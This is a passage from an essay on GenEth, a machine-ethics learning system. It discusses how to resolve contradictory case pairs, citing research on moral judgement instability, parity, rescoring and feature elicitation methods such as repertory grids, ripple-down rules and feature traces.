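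GenEth would not accept this dilemma as a case, because every differential is zero and the preferred action has to do better on at least one duty. Ties between different duties are harder to detect. If the benefit of a medicine exactly balances the patient's wish not to take it, the ethicist might pick notifying one day and not notifying the next, and the program would receive two rows that look just like cases B and C. A learned principle can rank two actions as equal, but the case format requires the ethicist to prefer one.

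Two actions may also fail to be equal even though neither is better. Ruth Chang (2002), in *The possibility of parity*, argues that such options can be "on a par", a fourth relation beside better, worse and equally good. For example, neither a career in accounting nor one in skydiving may seem better overall. A slightly higher salary would improve the accounting career, but it may still not be better than skydiving. If the two careers had been equal, even that small improvement would have made accounting better.

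An ethicist could use the same test on a suspect verdict. If making the medicine slightly more effective settles the matter in favour of notifying, the original choice may well have been a tie or close to one. If the choice remains unsettled, the options may be on a par. GenEth cannot record parity, because its principle sorts actions into ranked groups and treats the members of each group as equal. It would have to put both the ordinary accounting career and the improved one in the same group as skydiving, although the improved career is better than the ordinary one. Giving each option a range of values instead of a single value would not help, since Chang's *Parity, interval value, and choice* (2005) proves that such a model is incompatible with parity.

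Some philosophers doubt that parity exists. Chang uses a "chaining argument" to show that options on a par are comparable. Mozart was clearly more creative than a hopeless sculptor. If that sculptor improved very slightly, again and again, he would eventually be as good as Michelangelo. Chang argues that no tiny improvement could turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart and Michelangelo must be comparable too. Elson (2014) objects in *Heaps and Chains* that this is most plausibly a sorites, the kind of argument that "proves" a single grain of sand is a heap because removing one grain never stops a heap from being one.

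The outcome of that debate matters little for contradictory pairs. Whether the two actions are on a par, incomparable or too vaguely related to rank, neither is definitely better, so opposite picks do not conflict. If one action is better but the ethicist can't tell which, one of the picks is wrong, so the premise that both verdicts are correct is false.

The argument still works if the two actions are equally good in one of the cases. Suppose that not notifying is strictly better in case B, but that in case C the actions are equally good and the ethicist merely picked notifying. Notifying is then worse in B and just as good in C, so the cases differ morally despite having the same profile, and the profile is still missing something relevant. The argument fails only if the ethicist merely picked in both cases. An ethicist who is unsure about one case therefore has a good reason to check the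 other before looking for a new duty.

### From some difference to a duty

Suppose all four premises are true. Supervenience then guarantees that the two situations differ in some way, but any two real situations do. For example, the patients' pets have different names, and one patient took the call on a Tuesday. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Determination* gives the example of two people who are physically identical except that only one is wearing aftershave. Supervenience allows that difference to be why one is conscious and the other is not. It also allows a difference like that to be why a machine should notify the overseer about one patient and not the other, and only moral judgement rules this out.

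One can get a little further by imagining case B turning into case C one fact at a time. Each version along the way is a possible situation, and by strong supervenience its facts settle whether notifying is better. Notifying is not better at the start and is better at the end, so its status must change somewhere. Whichever fact changes at that point makes a moral difference in that setting. (If the steps are tiny, there may be no sharp point, as with the heap.)

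But the answer can depend on the order of the steps. Take a patient who refuses a medicine that would relieve serious symptoms, and suppose that an ethicist gives these verdicts:

| | No request for secrecy | Patient has asked the machine to keep health matters from the family |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer is a nurse | Notify | Notify |
| The overseer is the patient's daughter | Notify | Do not notify |

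If the profile records only harm, benefit and the refusal of the medicine, all four versions have the same numbers. Going from the top left version to the bottom right changes both the identity of the overseer and the patient's request. Whichever changes second makes the difference, because neither fact matters without the other. An ethicist who looks for a single fact to explain the difference will therefore find the wrong thing or nothing.

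This combination happens to have a convenient name, breach of confidence, and would make a sensible new feature. Supervenience guarantees only some "possibly very complex" property, as Väyrynen puts it, that is always accompanied by the moral one, and that property may not be as convenient. The complete description of a situation would do, even though it fits only exact duplicates. The relevant difference might also be inexpressible in human language, a possibility that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises against attempts to define supervenience in terms of descriptive words.

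A difference that explains one pair of verdicts also need not work the same way elsewhere. According to holism about reasons, it may count for nothing in another case, or even count the other way. A GenEth duty has to be more regular than that, since doing better on it can never make an action less preferable. Anderson and Anderson say that the difference between two cases "can be translated into" a difference in their features or degrees, but this step needs its own argument. They treat time and probability as "meta-features", which affect the values of features without being features. If the medicine would almost certainly help one patient and would probably do nothing for the other, the ethicist may need to rescore the benefit rather than add a duty.

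The program cannot close this gap by checking whether a new duty removes the contradiction. With differentials in the order harm, benefit, autonomy, cases B and C were (0, −2, 2) and (0, 2, −2), which add up to zero on every duty. Adding a fourth duty that favours the preferred action in case C and is irrelevant in every other case changes the rows to (0, −2, 2, 0) and (0, 2, −2, 2), which add up to (0, 0, 0, 2). This removes the contradiction, and the new column cannot create another among the existing cases because it contains no negative numbers. If only the patient in case C wore aftershave, a duty to notify overseers about patients who wear it would pass this check as easily as a duty to relieve suffering.

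## Ruling out wrong verdicts, wrong scores and coarse scales

A spurious duty can remove a contradiction as easily as a real one, so it makes sense to check simpler explanations first. GenEth's prompt lists the possible remedies without ranking them. A sensible order is to ask for both verdicts again, then have someone rescore both cases without seeing the verdicts, and only then try a wider range of degrees.

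This order starts with the remedies that require the fewest changes. Changing a verdict leaves the description of the cases as it is. Correcting a score affects one case. Widening the range of degrees for a duty means reviewing every case that involves that duty, and adding a new duty means reviewing every case.

### Asking for both verdicts again

Suppose an ethicist judges the same dilemma twice, and each judgement independently has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. The judgements differ if exactly one of them is wrong, which has a probability of 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18. The same probability applies to two cases that share a profile and deserve the same verdict, so nearly one such pair in five would look contradictory even though the description was complete.

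Asking about each case three times and taking the majority verdict helps a lot. The majority is wrong only if at least two of the three answers are wrong, which has a probability of 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028. Two majority verdicts then differ with a probability of 2 × 0.028 × 0.972, or about 5 per cent.

| Times the ethicist judges each case | Chance that the majority verdict is wrong | Chance of a false contradiction |
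|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 18% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.4% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 1.7% |

An apparent contradiction is also more likely to be real if real ones are common. Suppose one in ten pairs with the same profile deserve different verdicts. If the ethicist judges each case once, only 34 per cent of the apparent contradictions will be real. With three judgements per case, 66 per cent will be. The share of pairs that really conflict may well be higher than one in ten, since GenEth searches for them.

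An error rate of 10 per cent is plausible. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, had members of the public decide which of two fictional patients should get the only available kidney. Participants made 60 choices per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six comparisons appeared in every session, with the patients and their details in a different order. The researchers designed three of the six to be easy and three to be hard.

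The larger of their two studies analysed answers from 52 people. They made their own usual choice at least 99 per cent of the time on the easy comparisons and 86 to 88 per cent of the time on the hard ones, and only five of the 52 never changed an answer to any of the six. The average and spread for the least stable comparison imply that two answers from the same person would differ about 20 per cent of the time, close to the 18 per cent in the calculation above.

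Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, people changed their answers to repeated comparisons 6 to 20 per cent of the time, and more often when the comparison involved more trade-offs.

Neither study used ethicists, and both measured consistency, not correctness, so someone who gave the same wrong answer every time would count as perfectly stable. Still, both found that people changed their answers most when their own priorities favored the two patients almost equally. An ethicist using GenEth who has to think of a case like an earlier one, but with the opposite verdict, will naturally look near the point where the verdict changes. Verdicts in contradictory pairs may therefore be less stable than an ethicist's verdicts in general.

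The ethicist should judge each case again on another day, without a reminder of the first answer. Asking "Are you sure?" isn't enough. In the larger study by Boerstler and colleagues, participants had to confirm each choice in a window. They went back and changed it less than 2 per cent of the time, even on the hard comparisons, although their answers varied far more between occasions.

A changed answer isn't always a mistake. Keswani and colleagues found that people with stable answers came to rely on fewer features as the sessions went on. They may have been getting tired, or they may have been working out what they thought. The researchers argue that you can't tell which from choices alone, so it is worth asking for reasons as well. An ethicist's good reason for a new verdict should count for more than a two-to-one majority of earlier answers. If the answers keep changing in both cases,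 the two actions may be tied.

### Errors that are not independent

The 5 per cent figure assumes that each judgement is a fresh attempt. If the ethicist remembers the first answer and repeats it, asking three times leaves the rate of false contradictions at 18 per cent. Suppose instead that the ethicist has a settled mistaken view of 5 per cent of cases, and that occasional lapses make up the rest of the 10 per cent error rate. Asking three times removes most of the lapses but none of the settled mistakes, so false contradictions fall only to about 11 per cent.

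The verdict on one case can also affect the verdict on the next. Schwitzgebel and Cushman tested this on professional philosophers in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), using two versions of the trolley problem. In Switch, a bystander can save five people from a runaway boxcar by diverting it onto a side track, where it will kill one person. In Push, the bystander can save the five only by pushing a heavy man into the boxcar's path. Philosophers rated the two actions as morally equivalent 54 per cent of the time if they saw Switch first and 73 per cent of the time if they saw Push first. For those with a PhD in philosophy and a background in ethics, the figures were 50 and 75 per cent.

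The same researchers then looked for conditions that would remove the effect. *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015) describes an experiment with 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 other academics. Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds after reading each case and were told to think about variants of it and other ways of describing it. Neither this reflection nor expertise reduced the effect of order. Among philosophy professors specialising in ethics, 26 per cent gave a pair of trolley cases the same rating when Switch came first, and 56 per cent did so when it came second.

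Most of the shift came from Switch. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), its average rating across all participants was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, just past the neutral midpoint of 4. Push's average moved much less, from 5.5 to 5.2. *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) proposes that, in general, order affects ratings only of actions that people normally find acceptable, and only when those actions come straight after one that people find unacceptable.

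Wording had an even larger effect. Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked participants to choose between a safe and a risky response to a disaster. Among the philosophers, 79 per cent chose the risky response when the options gave the number of people who would die, compared with 32 per cent when equivalent options gave the number who would be saved.

GenEth's ethicist enters cases one after another, so effects like these could work in either direction. If the first verdict makes a matching second verdict more likely, there will be fewer false contradictions, but some real ones will disappear too. Asking for a case that contradicts an earlier one could make opposite verdicts more likely. If the ethicist has a 10 per cent chance of error on each case, the chance of a false contradiction ranges from zero, if the errors always coincide, to 20 per cent, if they never do.

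It would therefore be better to mix the two cases with unrelated ones, sometimes reverse their order, and vary the wording. Adding more ethicists helps less if they all see the same cases in the same order, because they may all make the same mistake.

All this should happen before anyone asks the ethicist to explain the difference between the cases. The doctrine of double effect holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect, which would explain why pushing the man is worse than diverting the boxcar. In the 2012 experiment, 62 per cent of philosophers who saw Switch first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46 per cent of those who saw Push first. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement*, concluded that some of them were choosing principles to justify judgements that the order of the cases had already influenced.

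The 2015 experiment did not reproduce that result. The figures were 59 per cent when Switch came first and 62 per cent when it came second, so the evidence on principles is much weaker than the evidence on verdicts. But if the effect is real, an ethicist who has to explain an accidental difference between two verdicts could easily come up with a duty that does so.

### Hooker and Kim's objection to intuition

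Some critics think that an ethicist's intuition is not a good foundation, however often it is repeated. Hooker and Kim, in *Toward Non-Intuition-Based Machine Ethics*, argue that an intuition is not an argument and that experiments have shown intuitions to be inconsistent and sensitive to irrelevant details. They also see a tension in basing a machine's ethics on unreliable human judgements when one of the main reasons for building autonomous vehicles is that human error causes accidents.

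The Andersons answer that ethicists are better at this than other people. Anderson and Anderson (2007), in *Machine Ethics*, describe ethics as a field that takes a lot of study and experience. In a 2011 passage quoted by Hooker and Kim, the Andersons wrote of "an expertise that comes from thinking long and deeply about ethical matters". Hooker and Kim reply that professionals' intuitions are not significantly different from anyone else's, but they admit in a footnote that the review they cite examines whether ethicists act consistently with their beliefs and does not directly study their intuitions.

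Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments are better evidence for the point. They also bear on the expertise defence, which Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* describes as the argument that findings about laypeople can't simply be extended to trained philosophers. Philosophical training didn't seem to help with order and framing effects, though ethicists do have a slight advantage over laypeople on some other biases.

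The Andersons' preference for cases on which ethicists agree is a better defence. In the kidney studies, individuals hardly ever changed their minds about the comparisons that nearly everyone judged alike. This defence works better for most of GenEth's training cases than for contradictory pairs, which are likely to involve closer calls.

Hooker and Kim also object that the program can do nothing when ethicists disagree. The Andersons would keep machines from deciding such cases, and when answering other critics in Poulsen, Byford and colleagues (2019), *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents*, they recommended keeping humans in the loop. Hooker and Kim reply that not choosing is itself a choice. For example, in the medication reminder case, bringing in a human means notifying the overseer, which is one of the two actions in dispute, so the machine cannot hand over the decision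 without making it.

Hooker and Kim would derive rules from the requirement that an agent's reasons be consistent. Someone who steals a watch because it is easy to get away with must suppose that everyone with the same reasons does the same. The shop would then lock up its watches, and stealing one would no longer be easy. Hooker and Kim also hold that an action violates autonomy when it interferes with another person's plans, but they don't analyse interference because they consider the concept clear enough for practical purposes. Someone would still have to judge whether notifying an overseer interferes with a patient's plan to skip a dose, so their approach still requires judgements about cases.

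The objection does show how little repeated questioning can establish. Kim, Hooker and Donaldson (2021) distinguish values as what people happen to prefer from values as ethical principles that can be reasonably defended. Asking an ethicist three times gives a more reliable record of what the ethicist thinks, but it does not establish whether the ethicist is right. If the verdicts still contradict each other, the ethicist may be making the same mistake each time.

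### Rescoring both cases blind

If both verdicts hold up, the next step is to check the scores. Whoever rescores the cases should see their descriptions and the definitions of the degrees, but not the verdicts. A scorer who knows the verdicts may adjust the scores to support them, perhaps without noticing.

GenEth's normal procedure does not prevent this, because the same ethicist supplies both the verdict and the degrees. The Andersons' earlier work also relied on ethicists' intuitions for both.

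Scores for the same case can vary. In case B, where the patient turns down a medicine that would bring a little extra comfort, Hooker and Kim score autonomy as +2 for not notifying and −2 for notifying, whereas GenEth uses +1 and −1. Either scale works if it is applied to every case. But one person might score case B as Hooker and Kim do while another scores case C, in which the medicine would end debilitating symptoms, on GenEth's original scale. The differentials for harm, benefit and autonomy, in that order, would then be (0, −2, 4) and (0, 2, −2), which add up to (0, 0, 2).

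The contradiction has disappeared because autonomy now seems to matter more in case B. But all we know from either description is that the patient doesn't want to take the medicine at that time. If the same person scores both cases on the wider scale, the differentials are (0, −2, 4) and (0, 2, −4), and the contradiction returns.

The same person should therefore score both cases, ideally along with several other cases so that the pair doesn't stand out. If a second scorer disagrees with the first, the definitions of the degrees probably need work. It also helps to ask the scorers in which case an action does more good, or shows less respect for the patient's wishes. They can answer this even if the scale has too few degrees to record the difference. If they consistently say that notifying does more good in case C, the two cases have the same score for benefit only because the scale is too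 coarse.

### Repairing case C

The ethicist resolved the contradiction between cases B and C by widening the range for benefit from ±1 to ±2. In case C, notifying then scored +2 on benefit and not notifying scored −2, while case B kept its old scores.

| | Harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case B (do not notify) | 0 | −2 | 2 |
| Case C (notify), before | 0 | 2 | −2 |
| Case C (notify), after | 0 | 4 | −2 |

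The two cases now add up to (0, 2, 0), so a principle can fit both. GenEth learned that one action is preferable to the other if it meets any of these conditions:

- its differential on harm is at least 1
- its differential on benefit is at least 3
- its differentials are at least −1 on harm, at least −3 on benefit and at least −1 on autonomy

The second condition is new and covers case C. Its bound is 3 because the principle must exclude the mirror image of case B, which has a benefit differential of 2. The third condition existed before, but without a bound on benefit. It needs one now because it would otherwise cover the mirror image of case C, (0, −4, 2). The Andersons report that the repaired principle gives the same answers for this dilemma as the principle from their earlier research.

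The repair is convincing because the two descriptions already contained the difference. One medicine makes the patient more comfortable, and the other gets rid of debilitating symptoms. Anyone would call the second a greater benefit, even without knowing the verdicts.

The ethicist has judged only one small benefit and one large one, so the figure of 3 is not a measurement of how much benefit outweighs a refusal. A medicine whose benefit falls between those two could score 1 or 2. If the patient refuses it and no harm is involved, that score decides whether the machine notifies the overseer, so part of the moral judgement is made when the medicine is scored.

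The new condition is also very broad, as it puts no limit on harm or autonomy. Suppose a medicine would bring a considerable benefit but also do some harm, and the patient refuses it. Notifying might then have differentials of (−2, 4, −2), which meet the second condition, while not notifying would have (2, −4, 2), which meet the first. Under the principle, each action would be preferable to the other, and the ethicist would have to supply another case to resolve the contradiction.

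### When a wider scale hides a missing duty

A wider scale can separate a contradictory pair only if some duty on the list favours an action more strongly in the case where that action is right. In cases B and C, notifying does more good in C, where it is right. A difference in the other direction would make the conflict worse. If the patient in case C had also refused more firmly, and the ethicist recorded only the firmer refusal, case C would become (0, 2, −4). The two cases would then add up to (0, 0, −2), which is still a conflict.

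But an ethicist can always remove a contradiction by giving one action a higher score on some duty, even if the real difference between the two actions has nothing to do with that duty.

The two patients refuse the same antibiotic, but only one could infect others on the ward. In MedEthEx's order of autonomy, nonmaleficence and beneficence, the differentials are (3, −2, −2) for accepting the noncontagious patient's refusal and (−3, 2, 2) for challenging the contagious patient's. If the ethicist scores the contagious patient's refusal as severely harmful on the nonmaleficence scale, which is meant for harm to the patient, the second set of differentials becomes (−3, 4, 2) and the contradiction disappears.

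This creates a conflict with MedEthEx's training case of the probably fatal infection. In that case, accepting the refusal was right, and the differentials were (3, −4, −4). Adding them to those of the rescored case gives (0, 0, −2), so no principle can fit both cases. The ethicist could widen the scale again, to ±3, and rescore the contagious case as (−3, 6, 2). The sum is then (0, 2, −2), which removes the conflict. But the scores now imply that spreading the infection is worse for the patient than probably dying of it.

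One safeguard is to write down what each new degree means before using it, and then rescore every case that involves the duty. "Debilitating symptoms will vanish" is a reasonable definition of +2 for benefit. But to fit the contagious case, the definition of a new degree of harm to the patient would have to mention the other people on the ward, which shows that the list of duties is incomplete.

The problem came to light only because the training set happened to include this case. Without it, the first rescoring would have gone through, and the program could have learned to challenge any patient with the same scores. That might include a patient with a severe but non-contagious illness who has made a fully autonomous decision to refuse treatment. The program would press that patient to reconsider because of a danger to other people that didn't exist.

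## Asking the expert what the difference is

Suppose the ethicist has stood by both verdicts under repeated questioning, a blind rescoring has confirmed the degrees, and no scale can honestly be widened to separate the two cases. The ethicist now has to name a difference that the program has no term for.

The contagious and noncontagious patients who refuse the same antibiotic are a good test case. The doctor should challenge the contagious patient's refusal. The differentials for autonomy, nonmaleficence and beneficence were (−3, 2, 2) for the contagious patient and (3, −2, −2) for the noncontagious patient.

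### GenEth's form

In GenEth, the ethicist answers in small steps, typing in a name for the feature, such as "risk of infecting others", and saying which action has it and to what degree. Anderson and Anderson define a feature's degree as positive if the feature is present in an action and negative if it is absent. Accepting the contagious patient's refusal leaves the risk in place, so accepting gets +1 and trying again gets −1.

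As with harm in case A, the program proposes a duty to minimise the feature. Once the ethicist confirms it, accepting scores −1 on the new duty and trying again scores +1. The other patient poses no risk to anyone, so both actions score 0 on it in that case. The differentials become (−3, 2, 2, 2) and (3, −2, −2, 0), which add up to (0, 0, 0, 2), so the two cases no longer contradict each other.

The form is well designed because the ethicist never has to think about differentials, and the confirmation step can catch a misdescribed case, as it did with the benefit of the medicine in case B. But every step depends on the name, and GenEth provides only a blank field for it. Its display links cases to the features they involve, which helps only with features that someone has already entered.

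The prompt could at least narrow the search, as it did in case B by asking for a feature that favoured not notifying. For a contradictory pair, it could specify that the missing feature must favour trying again more strongly for the contagious patient than for the other.

### Two alike and one different

In the 1950s, the psychologist George Kelly worked on the related problem of how to find out what distinctions a person makes without suggesting any. He thought that everyone experiences life through a personal system of "constructs", which Shaw and Thomas (1978), in *FOCUS on education*, compare to a pair of spectacles. To elicit a construct, an interviewer presents three items and asks how two of them are alike but different from the third. The person then rates all the other items, using that distinction as a scale. The resulting table is called a repertory grid.

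Shaw and Thomas show how much the answers vary when the items are mathematics, English literature and art. Jane pairs mathematics with literature because both are about a body of knowledge, while art is about self-expression. Philip pairs literature with art because they are about life, whereas mathematics is abstract. Mary thinks mathematics and literature are useful and art is a waste of time. All these answers are acceptable, since the aim is to learn how each person sees the subjects. An ethicist's answer must meet a higher standard, because it is supposed to give a reason for preferring one action to another.

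Shaw and Thomas's interactive program, PEGASUS, goes further and looks for items that the user has not yet told apart. In a sample session, a user called Arthur compared ways of learning on scales from 1 to 5. After four scales, two of the items looked almost the same:

| | Involvement (1) to remoteness (5) | Flexible (1) to rigid (5) | No equipment (1) to equipment (5) | Staff-organised (1) to self-organised (5) |
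|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutorial | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Seminar | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 |

The ratings for the tutorial and the seminar differed by 2 points out of a possible 16, so PEGASUS reported a match of 87 per cent and gave Arthur the option to split the pair. He took it, and when the program prompted him for a construct that separates the two, he named the size of the group. The program put the tutorial at 1 and the seminar at 5, and Arthur rated everything else. After seeing the full list, he moved the tutorial to 2 and the seminar to 3, then changed the seminar to 4. By the same arithmetic, the two items still matched at 80 per cent.

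An ethicist who has just thought of a difference may also exaggerate it. If the ethicist scored the new feature in every case at once, not only in the contradictory pair, they would have the same chance to correct the exaggeration.

Conversely, when two scales order the items in nearly the same way, PEGASUS prompts the user for an item that would score differently on each. Arthur's first two scales matched at 75 per cent, so he had to think of something that was involving but rigid, or flexible but remote. He came up with a programmed text. An ethicist who proposes a new duty could likewise be asked to describe a case in which it conflicts with the existing duty it most resembles. If there is no such case, the new duty may be the same as an existing one.

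Names are a poor guide to whether two people are scoring the same thing. PEGASUS-BANK, a version of PEGASUS, compares a user's ratings with an expert's, regardless of the words each chose. One user's "horrible creepy crawlies" matched a biologist's "arachnida". Two ethicists who resolve a contradiction with differently named features may likewise be scoring the same thing.

The PEGASUS program instructs users to choose constructs that divide the items into roughly equal groups. This would be a mistake in ethics, because a consideration such as the risk of infecting others may arise in only one case out of fifty and still decide that case.

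### Comparing more than two cases

In *Crowdsourcing Feature Discovery via Adaptively Chosen Comparisons*, Zou, Chaudhuri and Kalai (2015) used paid online workers to test whether comparing cases produces better features than describing them one by one. They first had ten workers tag ten video clips of American Sign Language signs, all performed by the same bearded man in a grey sweatshirt. The workers produced 33 tags, mostly about his hair, his clothes or his moving hands, and every tag fitted all ten clips equally well.

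The researchers then showed workers three examples and asked for a feature common to two of them but missing from the third. This worked better, but workers kept naming the same features. On random triples of signs, 60 per cent of answers were about whether the sign used one hand or two. So after each answer, the researchers had workers label the whole collection for the new feature, then showed only triples that no known feature could split. Once workers had mentioned gender, for example, every triple of faces was all male or all female.

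The table gives the average number of useful features after 35 questions. A feature counted as useful if it divided the collection reasonably well and did not largely repeat another one.

| Method | Signs | Faces | Ties, tiles and flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triples that known features cannot split | 24.5 | 25.3 | 19 |
| Random triples | 12.5 | 18.7 | 14 |
| Pairs that known features cannot split | 11.5 | 14.5 | 10.5 |
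| Tagging one example at a time | 9 | 13 | 12 |

Zou and colleagues also give a mathematical reason for avoiding known features. Suppose there are M independent features, each present in half the examples, and people always mention the most noticeable one that fits. Each feature then splits a random triple in the right way with probability 3 × (1/2)² × (1/2) = 3/8. The adaptive method needs at most 8M/3 questions on average, while choosing all the triples in advance requires at least 1.6^(M − 1). For 20 features, these bounds are about 53 and 7,556 questions.

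The two cases in a contradictory pair match on every known duty, so the ethicist can't answer by mentioning harm or autonomy again. The adaptive method is meant to create this kind of match, which a contradictory pair already has. The method did badly with pairs because a few good features soon distinguished every pair, leaving nothing to ask. That is less of a concern here because a contradictory pair still leaves the ethicist with a question to answer.

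The main weakness of a pair is that the two cases differ in too many accidental ways. Suppose there are a hundred irrelevant details, such as the day of the week, each present at random in half of all cases. About 50 of them will differ between any two cases. If the ethicist adds a second contagious patient with the same profile and verdict, only about 25 will be the same for both contagious patients but different for the other patient. With three cases on each side, about three will still line up with the verdicts. The ethicist is then asked what all the patients in one group have in common that none in the other group has.

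Zou and colleagues prove that larger groups are sometimes unavoidable. For any group size, they construct a collection with a feature that comparing smaller groups isn't guaranteed to reveal. But an ethicist who invents the extra cases after forming a theory about the difference will probably build the theory into them. Real cases, or cases from a colleague who knows only the profile, would be safer.

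The experiment measured how well features divided collections of pictures, and a moustache can do that as well as a smile. The result supports asking for comparisons, but it doesn't show whether people can identify the differences that matter morally.

### Showing the expert an earlier case

From 1984, a program called Garvan ES1 added clinical comments to patients' biochemistry reports in a hospital laboratory, and its rules needed constant correction. Paul Compton and R. Jansen responded by developing ripple-down rules, which Richards (2009) describes in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*. A program using this method stores the case that prompted each rule, which they call the rule's cornerstone case. When the expert disagrees with a conclusion, the program retrieves the cornerstone case behind it, and the expert picks a feature that distinguishes the new case from the old one.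 The program then adds an exception to the rule.

Richards illustrates this with animals. The program has been given a frog and has the rule that anything that croaks is a frog. The next animal is a toad, which also croaks. The expert enters "toad", compares it with the frog, and selects a difference, such as its short back legs. The program now classifies croaking animals with short back legs as toads, and still classifies the frog as a frog.

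Early systems gave the expert a list of the differences between the two cases, which made the choice easy. With a contradictory pair, that list would be empty, because the cases score the same on everything the program records. GenEth would have to show the ethicist the full written descriptions instead. These contain far more than the scores, including the infection, and the ethicist can mark the relevant passage before trying to name the difference.

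Judges do something similar when they distinguish a precedent, explaining why an earlier decision does not settle the case before them. *A Factor-Based Definition of Precedential Constraint* (Horty and Bench-Capon, 2012) makes this exact by describing a case by the factors that favour each side, and a decision by its outcome and the winning side's factors on which the court relied. The decision establishes that these factors outweigh all the losing side's factors in that case. It binds a later court if the later case has every factor the first court relied on and no new factors favouring the losing side.

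The noncontagious patient's refusal can be treated as a precedent. The doctor accepted it because it was fully autonomous, even though it meant some harm and a lost benefit to the patient. The contagious patient's refusal is just as autonomous and involves the same harm and lost benefit. A judge who wants the opposite result must therefore find a new factor in favour of trying again, such as the danger to the ward. If the second patient had been confused by fever, the judge could instead have pointed out that full autonomy, the reason for accepting the first refusal, was missing.

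This gives the ethicist better guidance than a repertory grid does. In a grid, any contrast that separates two items will do, whereas a distinction in law has to support the right side. *Piecemeal Knowledge Acquisition for Computational Normative Reasoning* (Canavotto and Horty, 2022) proposes building up a machine's norms in the same way, one decision at a time, with a robot childminder as one of its examples. However, Horty and Bench-Capon's model takes the possible factors as given. It can determine whether a factor is enough to distinguish a precedent, but someone still has to notice the factor.

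### Letting a program suggest the difference

CIGOL ("logic" spelled backwards) reverses the roles by proposing new concepts for its human teacher to name. *Machine Invention of First Order Predicates by Inverting Resolution* (Muggleton and Buntine, 1988) presents it as a program for inventing predicates, the properties and relations that appear in logical rules. From examples of one concept, CIGOL constructs simpler concepts that would help define the first. It also tests its generalisations by asking the teacher questions.

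An ethicist may find it easier to name a group of cases than to think of a feature from scratch. But CIGOL builds its concepts from what its rules and examples already contain. If two cases have identical rows of numbers, it can only use the verdicts to separate them, and a concept like "the cases where the machine should notify" just repeats the verdict. To suggest the missing feature, a program needs access to the written descriptions of the cases.

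Language models can use such descriptions. *Adaptive Language-Guided Abstraction from Contrastive Explanations* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses a language model to propose features that might explain a person's demonstrations to a robot. A standard learning method then weights each feature, and if the features still can't account for the demonstrations, the model proposes more. A model given both patients' notes could propose infection risk in the same way, along with a dozen other differences.

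*ClarifyDelphi*, by Pyatkin, Hwang and colleagues (2023), looks for a question instead of a feature. It builds on Delphi, a language model trained to predict people's moral judgements. Given a short description such as lying to a friend, ClarifyDelphi generates a question, and the training procedure produces two possible answers, one that makes the action look better and one that makes it look worse. The question earns a greater reward the more Delphi's judgements of the two differ. "Why did you lie to your friend?" earns a high reward because the lie might have saved the friend's life.

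For the antibiotic, a good question of this kind would be "Can the infection spread?" It asks about the patient, not the ethicist's thinking, so an ethicist could answer it for both cases without a theory of why the verdicts differ. The reward depends on Delphi's judgements, though, so a question that would change an expert's verdict but not Delphi's would score badly.

An ethicist who can't explain a pair of verdicts may readily accept the first respectable explanation the program suggests. The program should therefore ask for the ethicist's own ideas first, then present several differences in random order.

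### Showing a feature without naming it

Some features are easier to show than to describe. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning*, Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues (2020) studied a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee over a laptop. A person worried about a spill pushes the arm away. If the robot's features cover only things like the height above the table and the angle of the cup, they can't explain the push.

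The robot detects this by estimating how well its current features explain the person's behaviour. If the estimate falls below a threshold, it asks for "feature traces". To give one, the person moves the arm from a position where the missing feature is strong, directly above the laptop, to one where it has faded away. The robot assumes that the feature never increases during the trace, apart from some human error. By default it also assumes that the feature starts close to its maximum and ends close to zero, though the person can give other values. Every earlier position ranks above every later one, so a trace with 39 positions, the average in the experiments, provides 39 × 38 / 2 = 741 comparisons. The robot trains a small neural network on these comparisons, adds the result to its features, and then uses the original push to work out how much the new feature matters.

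Twelve people with technical backgrounds tried this in a simulator, giving ten traces for each of three features. The features they taught were much closer to an expert's than to random ones, and robots that used them learned people's preferences better than robots that learned from complete demonstrations. But Bobu and colleagues told the participants which features to teach, and did not test whether people can teach a feature they have noticed only implicitly. They also doubt that people would know how to demonstrate something as abstract as comfort.

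The ethicist's version of a trace would be a series of cases. The first patient could infect a ward full of frail people, the next could infect one healthy visitor, and the last could infect nobody. The series shows what the feature is and what its degrees mean before anyone asks what the doctor should do. Bobu and colleagues see teaching the feature separately as a main advantage of their method, since a demonstration has to teach what matters and how much it matters at the same time. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (2022) extends the method to robots that start with no features. People teach the robot one feature at a time, then teach it how to combine them. GenEth's ethicist normally supplies the feature, its degrees and the verdict together, and so is more tempted to adjust one to suit another.

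### Reasons for views people never expressed

All the methods that rely on the ethicist's own account share the risk that the reason given for a verdict had no influence on it.

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) demonstrated this in *Lifting the Veil of Morality* with a trick questionnaire. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). Some people rated general principles, and others rated statements about current controversies, such as whether the government should be forbidden to monitor email to combat crime and terrorism. A lightly glued slip of paper covered part of the first page. When participants turned the page over, the slip stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed reversed versions of some statements, with "forbidden" changed to "permitted" but the rating unchanged. The researchers then asked participants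 to read out three of their answers, two of them reversed, and explain them.

Participants noticed only 44 per cent of the reversals among the principles and 50 per cent among the controversies, even counting those who said afterwards that something had felt wrong. Sixty-nine per cent of people missed at least one reversal, and 53 per cent argued unequivocally for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. People missed fewer reversals of statements they had rated 1 or 9, but they still missed 31 per cent of them. Those who described their moral convictions as strong did no better than anyone else.

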